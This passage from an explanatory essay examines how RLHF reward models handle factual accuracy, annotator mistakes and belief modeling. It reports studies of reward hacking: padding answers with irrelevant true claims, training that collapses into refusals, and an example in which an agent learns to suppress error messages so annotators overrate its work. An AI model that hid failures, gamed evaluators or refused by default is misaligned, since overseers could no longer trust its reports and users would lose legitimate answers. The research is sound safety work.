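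Adding a detail term creates another exploit. A response with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8/11 ≈ 0.73 on the first term. Adding ten true statements unrelated to the request raises that score to 18/21 ≈ 0.86 and also raises the detail term. Only Q can offset these increases, and only if it has enough weight.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that this happens in practice. They rebuilt five published methods for improving factual accuracy, including the one with the detail term, and used each to train the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About two fifths of the long responses contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward with the detail term was higher for responses with more of these claims. None of the methods significantly beat the original model on the common tests, apart from two results on biographies.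 One was a gain of 0.017 in a score that combines accuracy and completeness. The other came from the model trained with FAITH, which had learned to give such short answers that its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average.

Rewarding models for declining to answer also caused problems. One of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for openly declining. An attempt with a chance c of being correct earns 2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than declining only when c is above two thirds. That threshold may be sensible for drug doses, but it makes declining the best policy on most hard questions. Amatya and colleagues found that training with the learning rate in the released code collapsed into refusals.

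These results are stronger evidence against these five versions of factuality rewards than against factuality rewards in general. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, on one small model, and often with less training than in the original work, including a tenth of the published training for the method with the detail term. They also note that a lack of improvement on their metrics doesn't rule out real gains in accuracy.

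The metrics depend heavily on the source used to check claims. When the researchers checked biographical claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for the methods that write long responses, and their ranking changed. A true claim counts the same as a false one if the search finds no support for it. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

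### Putting a price on false claims

Most requests call for both accuracy and good judgment, so a developer who separates the two has to combine them again. FLAME, another method that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, sorts requests into two groups. It ranks responses to fact-seeking requests by their share of supported claims and the rest by how well they follow instructions. This works for "When was Marie Curie born?" and for a request for a poem, but a message from someone worried about a lump belongs in both groups.

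A developer could instead ask one group of annotators which response they prefer and another group, equipped with sources, to mark the false claims. The two kinds of data then feed a single reward:

r = preference score − λ × (number of false claims).

Here λ is the amount subtracted from the preference score for each false claim. In the seasons example, the false answer leads by 0.85 on preference and contains one false claim, so λ must exceed 0.85 for the true answer to score higher. A more popular falsehood requires a larger λ. If 95% of annotators prefer the false answer, its lead is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. The table shows how often the trained system gives the false answer at β = 3 if both answers were equally likely before training.

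| Price of a false claim, λ | False answer that 70% prefer | False answer that 95% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 39% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 3% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 4% |

Setting λ to 2 almost eliminates the first falsehood and barely affects the second. The developer might then set λ very high, but this penalizes useful answers. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a detailed reply with twelve true claims and one false one to a single vague sentence with no errors. Before the penalty, the detailed reply scores 2.20 higher. At λ = 3 the vague sentence scores 0.80 higher, and at β = 3 the system would choose it about 92% of the time. If the checker had rejected a true claim by mistake, the system would lose the better reply for no benefit.

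Counting false claims also gives a wrong birthday the same weight as a wrong drug dose. Developers could ask annotators how serious each kind of error is, since that is a question about values, which the second view leaves to annotators. They could likewise subtract a penalty for agreeing with the user.

The preference score causes a subtler problem, because annotators usually consider accuracy when they choose between two answers. In the toy formula, the pull toward the distance explanation is w(2q − 1) + v·s. The annotator with w = 2 and q = 0.71 preferred that explanation only because they thought it was correct. If the developer tells annotators to ignore accuracy and they manage to do so, this person's preference disappears and any positive λ is enough to favor the truth. The annotator with w = 1, q = 0 and v·s = 1.85 knew the explanation was wrong and chose it for its readability. If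 they ignore accuracy, their preference for it grows from 0.85 to 1.85.

For the second annotator, setting λ = 1 would match the weight they put on accuracy, and the false answer would still win by 0.85. Setting λ above 1.85 would make the true answer win, but it would overrule a well-informed person's priorities. A developer might have good reason to do that, for instance because a child who reads the false answer would bear the consequences of the annotator's taste. Choosing λ therefore requires a judgment about whose interests count and how much accuracy matters, which fact-checking can't settle.

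Asking about correctness separately from helpfulness doesn't guarantee separate answers either. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and again for correctness. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses that several people had rated in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Ratings of the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases for helpfulness and 42% for correctness, so people agreed only slightly more about accuracy than about helpfulness. An annotator who believes the distance explanation will give it full marks for correctness, so people who rate accuracy need both a different question and better evidence than people who state preferences.

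### Reference answers can be wrong

Many verifiers compare the system's answer with a reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct. A person usually wrote the reference answer, and it records what they believed.

Even experts can get reference answers wrong, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

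A disagreement with the model prompted each of these corrections. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale, audited six widely used physics benchmarks and traced 308 apparent model errors to their sources:

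| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 | 31% |
| Actual mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

The auditors found flaws in 86 of 202 physics questions (43%) in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. For this benchmark, they examined only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so the true figure may be higher. Some flaws were wrong answers and others were missing assumptions. One problem in another benchmark, CritPt, asked for the energy of a quantum system without fixing a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. Graders made simpler mistakes. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18.

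As models improve, errors in the dataset account for a larger share of the disagreements between model and dataset. Suppose 95% of reference answers are right and the model's errors are independent of the dataset's. If the model is right 80% of the time, then among the cases where exactly one of them is wrong, the reference answer is wrong in 17%. If the model is right 98% of the time, the figure is 72%, so a reward based on the dataset would penalize the model for a correct answer in most of these cases. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on data with such errors can penalize correct reasoning.

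The damage from errors in the reference answers depends on the kind of error. Scattered algebra mistakes, like an annotator's misclicks, shrink the reward for correct answers but don't reverse it. But if everyone who wrote the reference answers learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the system will learn it too. The second view then has the problem it was meant to solve, though probably less often, because a physicist can usually find out who was right by recalculating a disputed result, while a vote among annotators provides no such check.

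### How reward models score on facts and on preferences

Where no verifier exists, a developer may still hope that an ordinary reward model is good at telling true answers from false ones. Several benchmarks now test this ability separately from how well the model predicts people's tastes.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests factuality by giving a reward model four responses to a real user's request, only one of which is accurate. Random guessing would score 25%. The best scores published with the benchmark were 87% for LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b and 85% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The Skywork model scored 98% on a test of spotting off-topic answers, so it was noticeably worse at spotting factual errors.

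Another benchmark, PPE, has a preference part and a correctness part. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the preference part as 16,000 pairs that people compared on the website Chatbot Arena. The correctness part uses tasks with known answers, including mathematics, code and exam questions. The table combines factuality scores from Malik and colleagues with PPE scores from Wang and colleagues for four reward models that both groups tested.

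| Reward model | Factuality, RewardBench 2 | Correctness, PPE | Human preference, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.6% | 63.9% | 62.4% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 60.4% | 60.2% |

The first two models are almost level on factuality but twenty points apart on correctness, so a good score for spotting errors in chat responses does little to predict how well a model judges mathematics or code. Models can also rank in opposite orders on preference and correctness. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM-27B beats Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B on preference, 64.7% to 59.2%, but loses to it on correctness, 59.8% to 64.1%. A developer who picked the better predictor of people's preferences would get the model that is worse at recognizing right answers.

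The reverse also holds. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective preferences. All seven scored between 60% and 69%, although their overall scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59% to 84%. This fits the idea that accuracy and taste need different kinds of feedback, but people also disagree more about taste, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences.

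Factuality scores also depend on reference answers, which in RewardBench 2 came from language models. Malik and colleagues had two models independently judge the accuracy of each response and kept the label only if both agreed. The researchers spot-checked examples, but an error shared by both models could still go undetected.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for such mistakes by comparing how 114 AI models answered each question. A label is suspect if stronger models agree with it less often than weaker ones do. The method flagged about 10% of the factuality questions they examined from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used in place of a full human review, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels across the study's seven benchmarks to be wrong. The method can't detect an error that the strongest models all share, and it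 may wrongly flag a correct label on a hard question if those models all choose the same tempting wrong answer.

Land and Bikel then checked how often reward models agreed with the flagged labels on preference-style benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with them 78% of the time, while other reward models averaged 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data is not public. Either way, some of its high score may come from fitting the benchmarks' labels rather than from judging facts correctly.

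### Questions that no verifier settles

A verifier checks only what its designer specified. RewardBench 2 also tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and a short program checks whether each response complies. Land and Bikel's method flagged 21% of the labels in this part. When they read flagged items from the various benchmarks, they often found that the official winner followed the literal rule but a rejected response did more of what the user wanted. Similarly, every claim in a summary of a medical trial can pass a check even if the summary omits the most important side effect.

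Some tasks have a verifier that nobody can use when it is needed. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a live customer-service system, where checking whether an agent can issue a refund would require issuing it. Developers often ask a language model to read the agent's record and judge whether the agent succeeded, but such judges tend to pass failed work when the account of it is fluent. In one test, a judge with generic instructions passed 17% of failed attempts. Instructions refined on attempts with known outcomes cut this to 12%, though the difference was only three cases.

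Most advice has no verifier. Wang and colleagues write that mathematics and code have ground-truth signals, but general conversation "has no such oracle". Whether someone should confront a sibling about money depends on how the sibling will react, how much their friendship matters and how much risk the person can tolerate. A fact-checker can correct a claim about inheritance law within the advice, but it can't score the advice itself.

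Research has the same limit, even in the most formal fields. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether it proves a pointless identity or a famous conjecture. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They argue that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory, found a good question about it and turned that question into a concrete problem. They say they can't quantify it, but in their experience, agents asked to propose problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting.

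A developer who wants to reward good advice or good research questions has to ask annotators, unless the truth can be read from a model's internal states, which researchers are also attempting. The second view allows developers to ask annotators here, since it assigns them questions of value. But people often value a thing for what they expect it to lead to. A physicist may favor a problem because they think its solution would explain a puzzling experiment, and they may be wrong about the experiment. Their answer to a question about value then contains a factual mistake, with no verifier to catch it.

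## The case for modeling annotators' beliefs to recover their values

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used annotators' comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The annotators saw the scene from only one angle, and they approved when the hand hovered between the camera and the ball because it seemed to be holding it. The hand learned to hover there instead of grasping the ball (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

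These annotators reasonably wanted a hand that could pick up a ball, and they mistakenly believed they were watching one. On the third view of what a reward model should do, the developer should treat their approval as approval of the grasp they thought they saw. The labels then count as evidence that people value grasping, and a reward model that can tell grasping from hovering should give hovering a low score.

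OpenAI fixed the problem more simply, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that annotators could judge depth. When a developer can correct the annotators' view this easily, they have little reason to do anything else. But an AI agent may leave thousands of lines of logs that nobody has time to read, and a visual aid won't help a physicist who favors a research problem because of a mistaken belief about an experiment.

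For such cases, the developer needs a belief model, an explicit account of what an annotator thinks happened, given what the annotator saw. Take the annotator who cares only about accuracy and feels a pull of 0.85 toward the distance explanation of summer. Suppose they tell the developer they are 71% sure it is right. In the toy formula the pull is w(2q − 1), so the weight they put on accuracy is

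w = 0.85 / (2 × 0.71 − 1) ≈ 2.

The distance explanation is false, so if the same person knew the facts, q would be 0 and the pull would be −2, a 2-point preference for the true answer. At β = 3, starting from even odds, a system trained on the corrected score would give the true answer more than 99% of the time.

Besides the label, the correction requires information about what the annotator believed and what is true. A belief model therefore can't replace verifiers, because someone still has to check the astronomy. Its advantage is that the annotator's own concern for accuracy determines how heavily to penalize false claims. A developer who instead subtracts a penalty λ for each false claim has to choose λ.

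### What people would want if they knew more

The corrected score predicts a choice that nobody made. A developer who treats it as the annotator's real preference has to assume that people's informed preferences are better evidence of their values than their actual preferences are. Many philosophers have held a similar view, that a person's good is what they would want if fully informed.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking barely affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help this person smoke. On his account, the case arises because people value many things for their expected effects on other things, as when someone wants a vaccination because they don't want the flu. The value of an outcome to a person is then its value in itself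 plus the difference they think it makes to everything else they care about.

Suppose a smoker gets 3 units of enjoyment from smoking and values staying healthy at 100. If they think smoking has no effect on their health, smoking is worth 3 to them. If it actually lowers their chance of staying healthy by ten percentage points, the same basic values make it worth 3 − 10 = −7.

De Font-Reaulx cites two older discussions that differ on how far to carry this. In 1979, Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he thinks is gin. Williams thought the man had no reason to drink it. Peter Railton went further in 1986. He tied a person's good to what an idealized adviser, the same person with full knowledge of their own circumstances and psychology, would want the actual person to want. He didn't use what the adviser would want for themselves,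 because a fully informed person has different needs.

In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether such an adviser makes sense. They argued that some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, and that living it changes the person. Someone who has been both a monk and a gambler may no longer be able to see either life as a newcomer would. After enough such experiences, the adviser is practically a stranger, and it's unclear why anyone should defer to a stranger's tastes.

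Information can also change a desire without showing that the desire was mistaken. A vivid account of digestion might permanently put somebody off eating in company, but that wouldn't make their earlier dinners with friends a mistake. Other desires survive any amount of information. John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass was this man's good. Readers who find that absurd conclude that a person's good can't depend only on informed desire. Respect also matters, since the smoker may be better off without cigarettes and still be entitled to an assistant that orders them when asked.

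Defenders of belief models can avoid most of this, because they only need to replace one false belief with a true one and keep the rest of the person the same, which doesn't require an adviser who knows everything. The annotators who approved of the hovering hand would have withdrawn their approval if they had seen it from the side, and we don't need a theory of the good to predict that. The smoker is a harder case, because learning about lung disease could make smoking less enjoyable as well as less prudent, and a calculation that holds the enjoyment fixed at 3 would miss this. The proposal is therefore most convincing when the annotator is mistaken about a plain fact about what happened and their values don't depend on what they believe about it.

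Christiano's approval-directed agent also relies on what a person would think with more information. But in training he would have the operator do the reflecting, whereas a belief model has to predict what the person would conclude.

### Inferring tastes from a mistaken route

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already turned this kind of inference into a program. Methods that learn preferences from behavior usually treat mistakes as random noise. Evans and his coauthors objected that people's mistakes follow patterns, and that a model can predict someone's behavior well while getting their values wrong.

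Their program takes as input the route a simulated person walks through a small town to find something to eat. It has a model of many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. For each walker, it calculates the probability that they would take the observed route. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn these figures into probabilities for the possible combinations of tastes and beliefs.

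In one case, the walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. The route is good evidence that they like noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed. A program that assumed the walker had full knowledge couldn't account for the possibility that they thought it was open.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human onlookers, 40 of whom wrote explanations of this route. The three kinds of explanation that people gave most often were also the three that the program ranked highest. In another test, the walker chose a donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% chance that the walker really preferred the café, with temptation explaining the donut visits, and 54% of 50 onlookers also thought the walker preferred the café. The onlookers' figure had a margin of error of seven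 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The comparison also shows only that the program's inferences resemble people's. The walkers were simulated, so the inferences couldn't be checked against what real walkers said they wanted.

### Choosing by what seems to have happened

In RLHF the annotator makes the choices, so a developer can treat the annotator as Evans and colleagues treated the walker. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when annotators see only part of what an AI system did.

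Let x stand for everything that happened during a task, and let G(x) be its true return, the total reward the annotator would assign with a full view. The annotator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what lies behind it. Write B(x | o) for the probability the annotator gives to x after seeing o. These probabilities make up the belief matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible course of events. The annotator judges an observation by the average return of what might have produced it:

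(B·G)(o) = Σₓ B(x | o) G(x).

The choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these averages as the scores:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)).

Lang and colleagues also include a constant for how consistently the annotator chooses, but it makes no difference here. If a grasp is worth 10, a miss is worth 0, and the annotator is 90% sure that a clip shows a grasp, then the clip's expected value to the annotator is 9, whether or not the hand actually grasped the object.

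Standard RLHF treats the annotator as having seen everything. If each course of events always produces the same observation, and there is enough data, the reward model gives x the score (B·G)(o), where o is what x looks like. Training then raises the average of that score. In a blog post about the paper, Lang reorders the sum to make the consequence plain. The developer wants to maximize

J = Σₓ (how often x happens) × G(x),

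but training maximizes

J_obs = Σₓ (how strongly the annotator believes in x, on average) × G(x).

The system can therefore improve its score by doing better work or by giving the annotator a better impression of the same work.

Lang and colleagues define two errors to classify what goes wrong. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of it. Each error is zero when there is no such gap. They then compare the trained system with a truly optimal one.

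**Deceptive inflation** occurs when the annotator's average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher for the trained system than for the optimal one. Lang and colleagues call this deception because the system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require intent.

**Overjustification** means that the trained system has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. The annotator overlooks less of the good work, but the system gives up too much to make that work visible. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

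Their theorem applies when each course of events always produces the same observation. Suppose standard RLHF selects a system that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal system isn't one that RLHF would select. Then the selected system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any system,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Moving from the optimal system to the selected one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left-hand side goes up. The right-hand side must then go up too, which means that overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

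The theorem doesn't show how large either fault will be, and it describes the best possible result of training rather than what a real algorithm reaches. It is still useful as a complete list of the ways training can go wrong when it rewards appearances. Lang's post also gives a version for answers that are either true or false. If training doesn't change how often the system is right, then after training annotators should approve a larger share of its wrong answers, reject a smaller share of its right ones, or both.

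An annotator comparing two explanations of summer can read every word of both, so nothing is hidden in Lang and colleagues' sense. They don't consider annotators who lack expertise or time. B may contain any beliefs, reasonable or not, so the formula would cover the seasons example if "which explanation is true" counted as a part of x that the annotator can't see.

### An agent that hides its errors

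Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software. It first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Success is worth 10 points and failure −5. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. The annotator deducts a further k points for a hidden failure.

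A log that mentions only the drivers could therefore mean that the agent either stopped or hid a failure. Here, h is the probability the annotator gives to a hidden failure. The next table shows two cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with k = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, 50% chance of success | Apparent return, h = 50% | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, h = 90% |
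|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the best policy is to install openly, but standard RLHF selects hiding. This is deceptive inflation, because the annotator overestimates the hiding agent by 1.5 points on average. A visible failure costs the agent 5 points compared with stopping. A hidden one costs h(5 + k) in the annotator's eyes, so hiding pays whenever

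h < 5 / (5 + k).

The annotator must be more than 83% sure of foul play to remove the advantage of hiding when k = 1, but only 25% sure when k = 15.

The second case shows that an annotator's suspicion can also make RLHF select the wrong behavior, a problem called overjustification. Installing CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop without trying. But the annotator is so wary that a log with no mention of CUDA looks very bad to them, so RLHF selects an agent that attempts the installation openly, and usually fails, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

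A second task reverses the meaning of silence. The agent installs the programming language Python (worth 1 point) and may then try to install NumPy, a mathematics package (5 for success, −1 for failure). By default the log shows only errors, so silence could mean success. A "verbose" setting also reports successes, but the annotator deducts a point for the annoyingly long output. If the annotator is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. If the annotator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to use the verbose setting.

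### Training with the belief model

Lang and colleagues then gave the learning method the correct matrix B. The standard method fits returns that explain the choices directly, while the belief-aware method fits returns G such that B·G explains them. They tried both methods on the four cases, with a simulated annotator and k = 1.

| Task and chance of success | What the annotator makes of silence | Standard method learned to | Belief-aware method learned to | Best policy |
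|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors | install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | install openly | stop | stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of success | skip NumPy | install with default log | install with default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of success | use verbose log | install with default log | install with default log |

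The standard method missed the best policy every time, and the belief-aware method found it in three cases out of four.

The third row shows how the correction works. The annotator's choices imply that a silent log is worth 5.5 to them. That value is an average weighted by their beliefs, with 10% on "the agent skipped NumPy" and 90% on "NumPy is installed". The first possibility is worth 1, which the method can work out from other runs whose logs the annotator reads correctly. The second must then be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6, which is the correct value. The annotator in the last row puts 90% on the agent having skipped NumPy and values the same silent log at only 1.5, but (1.5 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.1 is also 6. The method therefore recovers the same values from two annotators whose opposite beliefs led them to give very different labels.

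The failure in the first row arises because the annotator can't tell two kinds of success apart. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds. If the annotator thinks them equally likely, true values of 10 and 10 lead to the same choices as 16 for a success with errors switched off and 4 for a success with errors left on. Lang and colleagues call such differences, which no amount of feedback can reveal, the ambiguity. Even a small error of this kind can do harm here. If the method settles on anything above 10.5 for the first kind and below 9.5 for the second, with everything else correct, hiding errors becomes the better policy under the learned values.

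The second row has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. Their theory therefore predicts only two of the successes, both on the NumPy task, where the ambiguity is zero. They also construct an example in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does, so a belief model can make things worse if the developer picks the wrong one.

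The tests also gave the method the simulated annotator's exact choice probabilities and exact beliefs, which no developer will have. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in B leads to only a small error in the inferred returns, but how small it has to be depends on the case. If the developer thinks the annotator in the third row is 80% sure of success when the true figure is 90%, the inferred value of a quiet success rises from 6 to about 6.6, and the agent still learns the best policy. In the last row, an error of the same size, 20% instead of 10%, lowers the value to 3.5, and the agent goes back to the verbose setting. An annotator who barely considers the true explanation reveals little about its value, so the method has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies any error in it.

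For realistic tasks, nobody could write B down in full, and people don't have beliefs about every detail of what a computer did. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what annotators expect about the few features that matter to them, an approach that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops. They also suggest giving annotators a full view of some runs, or letting them question the AI system about what it did.

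### Beliefs about what the AI system can do

An annotator who sees everything that happened may still choose based on a doubtful belief about what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Both test drives end safely, and an annotator who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives less skillfully than that annotator assumed, it will have learned to take a road where a small mistake is fatal.

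In their preference model, annotators compare actions by how well things would go if the system then behaved as they expect. They argue that annotators should ideally expect what the system will be able to do after training, which may be far from perfect. For a simple setting with noise-free labels, they prove that if an annotator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10.

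They tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moves at random some fraction of the time, and simulated annotators label its routes based on what they assume that fraction to be, which may be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Error rate annotators assume | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
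| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, though only narrowly when the true rate was 30%. In the other column, where the true rate was 10%, assuming a flawless agent gave a better result. When annotators were overconfident in the clumsier agents, those agents learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off.

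To test whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues divided 259 participants into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow vehicle in one and wait behind it in the other.

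After attention checks and trimming to make the groups equal, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward the cautious clips than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen the good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

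This is fair evidence that beliefs about a system's abilities can influence labels. It is weak evidence of how much they do so in practice, because the analysis left out nearly half of the participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence. The labels also weren't used to train a car. But the result complicates belief modeling. Someone might vote for the cautious clip because they care a great deal about safety or because they have just watched a crash, and a developer who knows only what was in the two clips can't tell which.

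Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct annotators' beliefs than their labels. They recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them typical behavior from its latest version as training goes on. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could use the same technique to get whatever labels it wanted by hiding the system's crashes.

### Weighting annotators by what they know

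A developer may not need a complete belief model. The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values, given their knowledge and judgment. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes a method for learning each annotator's competence and the scores at the same time from the comparisons.

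A simple way to include competence is to multiply the score gap d by a number m for each annotator, so that the probability of choosing an answer becomes σ(m·d). When m is near zero, the annotator's choices are modeled as close to coin flips and have little influence on the scores. Suppose that nine in ten annotators know little astronomy and 70% of them choose the distance explanation, while one in ten are experts and only 10% of those choose it. The false answer then gets 64% of the votes, and the ordinary model scores it 0.58 higher than the true one. If the developer sets m to 0.1 for the first group and 2 for the experts, the true answer scores 0.70 higher in the best fit.

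The adjustment works here because the annotators differ and the developer knows who the experts are. If every annotator belonged to the first group and had an m of 0.5, fitting the model to the 70% vote would double the score gap in favor of the false answer, from 0.85 to about 1.7. A positive m means that an annotator is noisy but tends to pick the correct answer, which isn't true of annotators who share a misconception about the question. To correct for the misconception, the developer has to know what the annotators believe, and could find out by asking them why summers are hot before showing them the two answers.

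## How far annotator error is systematic

Asking annotators why summers are hot before they compare the answers takes time and money, and is only worth doing if annotators often share mistakes. If nearly all their errors were random, their average judgment would get closer to the truth as more labels were collected, and it would hardly matter whether a reward model tracked that average or the truth.

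The evidence concerns three gaps: between labels and the facts, between labels and what the same annotators would choose on another day or after more thought, and between a reward model and the labels it learned from. Each gap needs its own measurement, because an annotator can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, and compared the results with ordinary answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the reported share of answers in which each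 group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in authoritative ones. They also ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Because they missed more errors as the tone became more confident, training on their judgments rewards a confident tone. If they had missed errors equally often in every style, the signal favoring accurate answers would only have become weaker, as it does with random error.

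The researchers' own ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because they divided their sample among five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), leaving about 60 answers for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much too large to be explained by the small sample. The models are from 2023 and out of date, but the result is mainly about the people reading the answers.

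Other annotators scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This may be partly because assertive answers were better, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias. In a separate test on 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. An answer's failure on one criterion also affected its ratings on others. When Hosking and colleagues showed annotators an answer written for a different request, the annotators rated it as less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

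*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also found that people often overlook errors. It reexamined a dataset in which people had explained the factual errors in summaries but had left some out. An AI system that correctly reported one of the missing errors would have been penalized. The researchers had a language model suggest further errors, which human experts then accepted or rejected. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) manually checked 108 places where people had marked faults in texts and found that only 45.3% of the marks were correct, about the same share as for language models.

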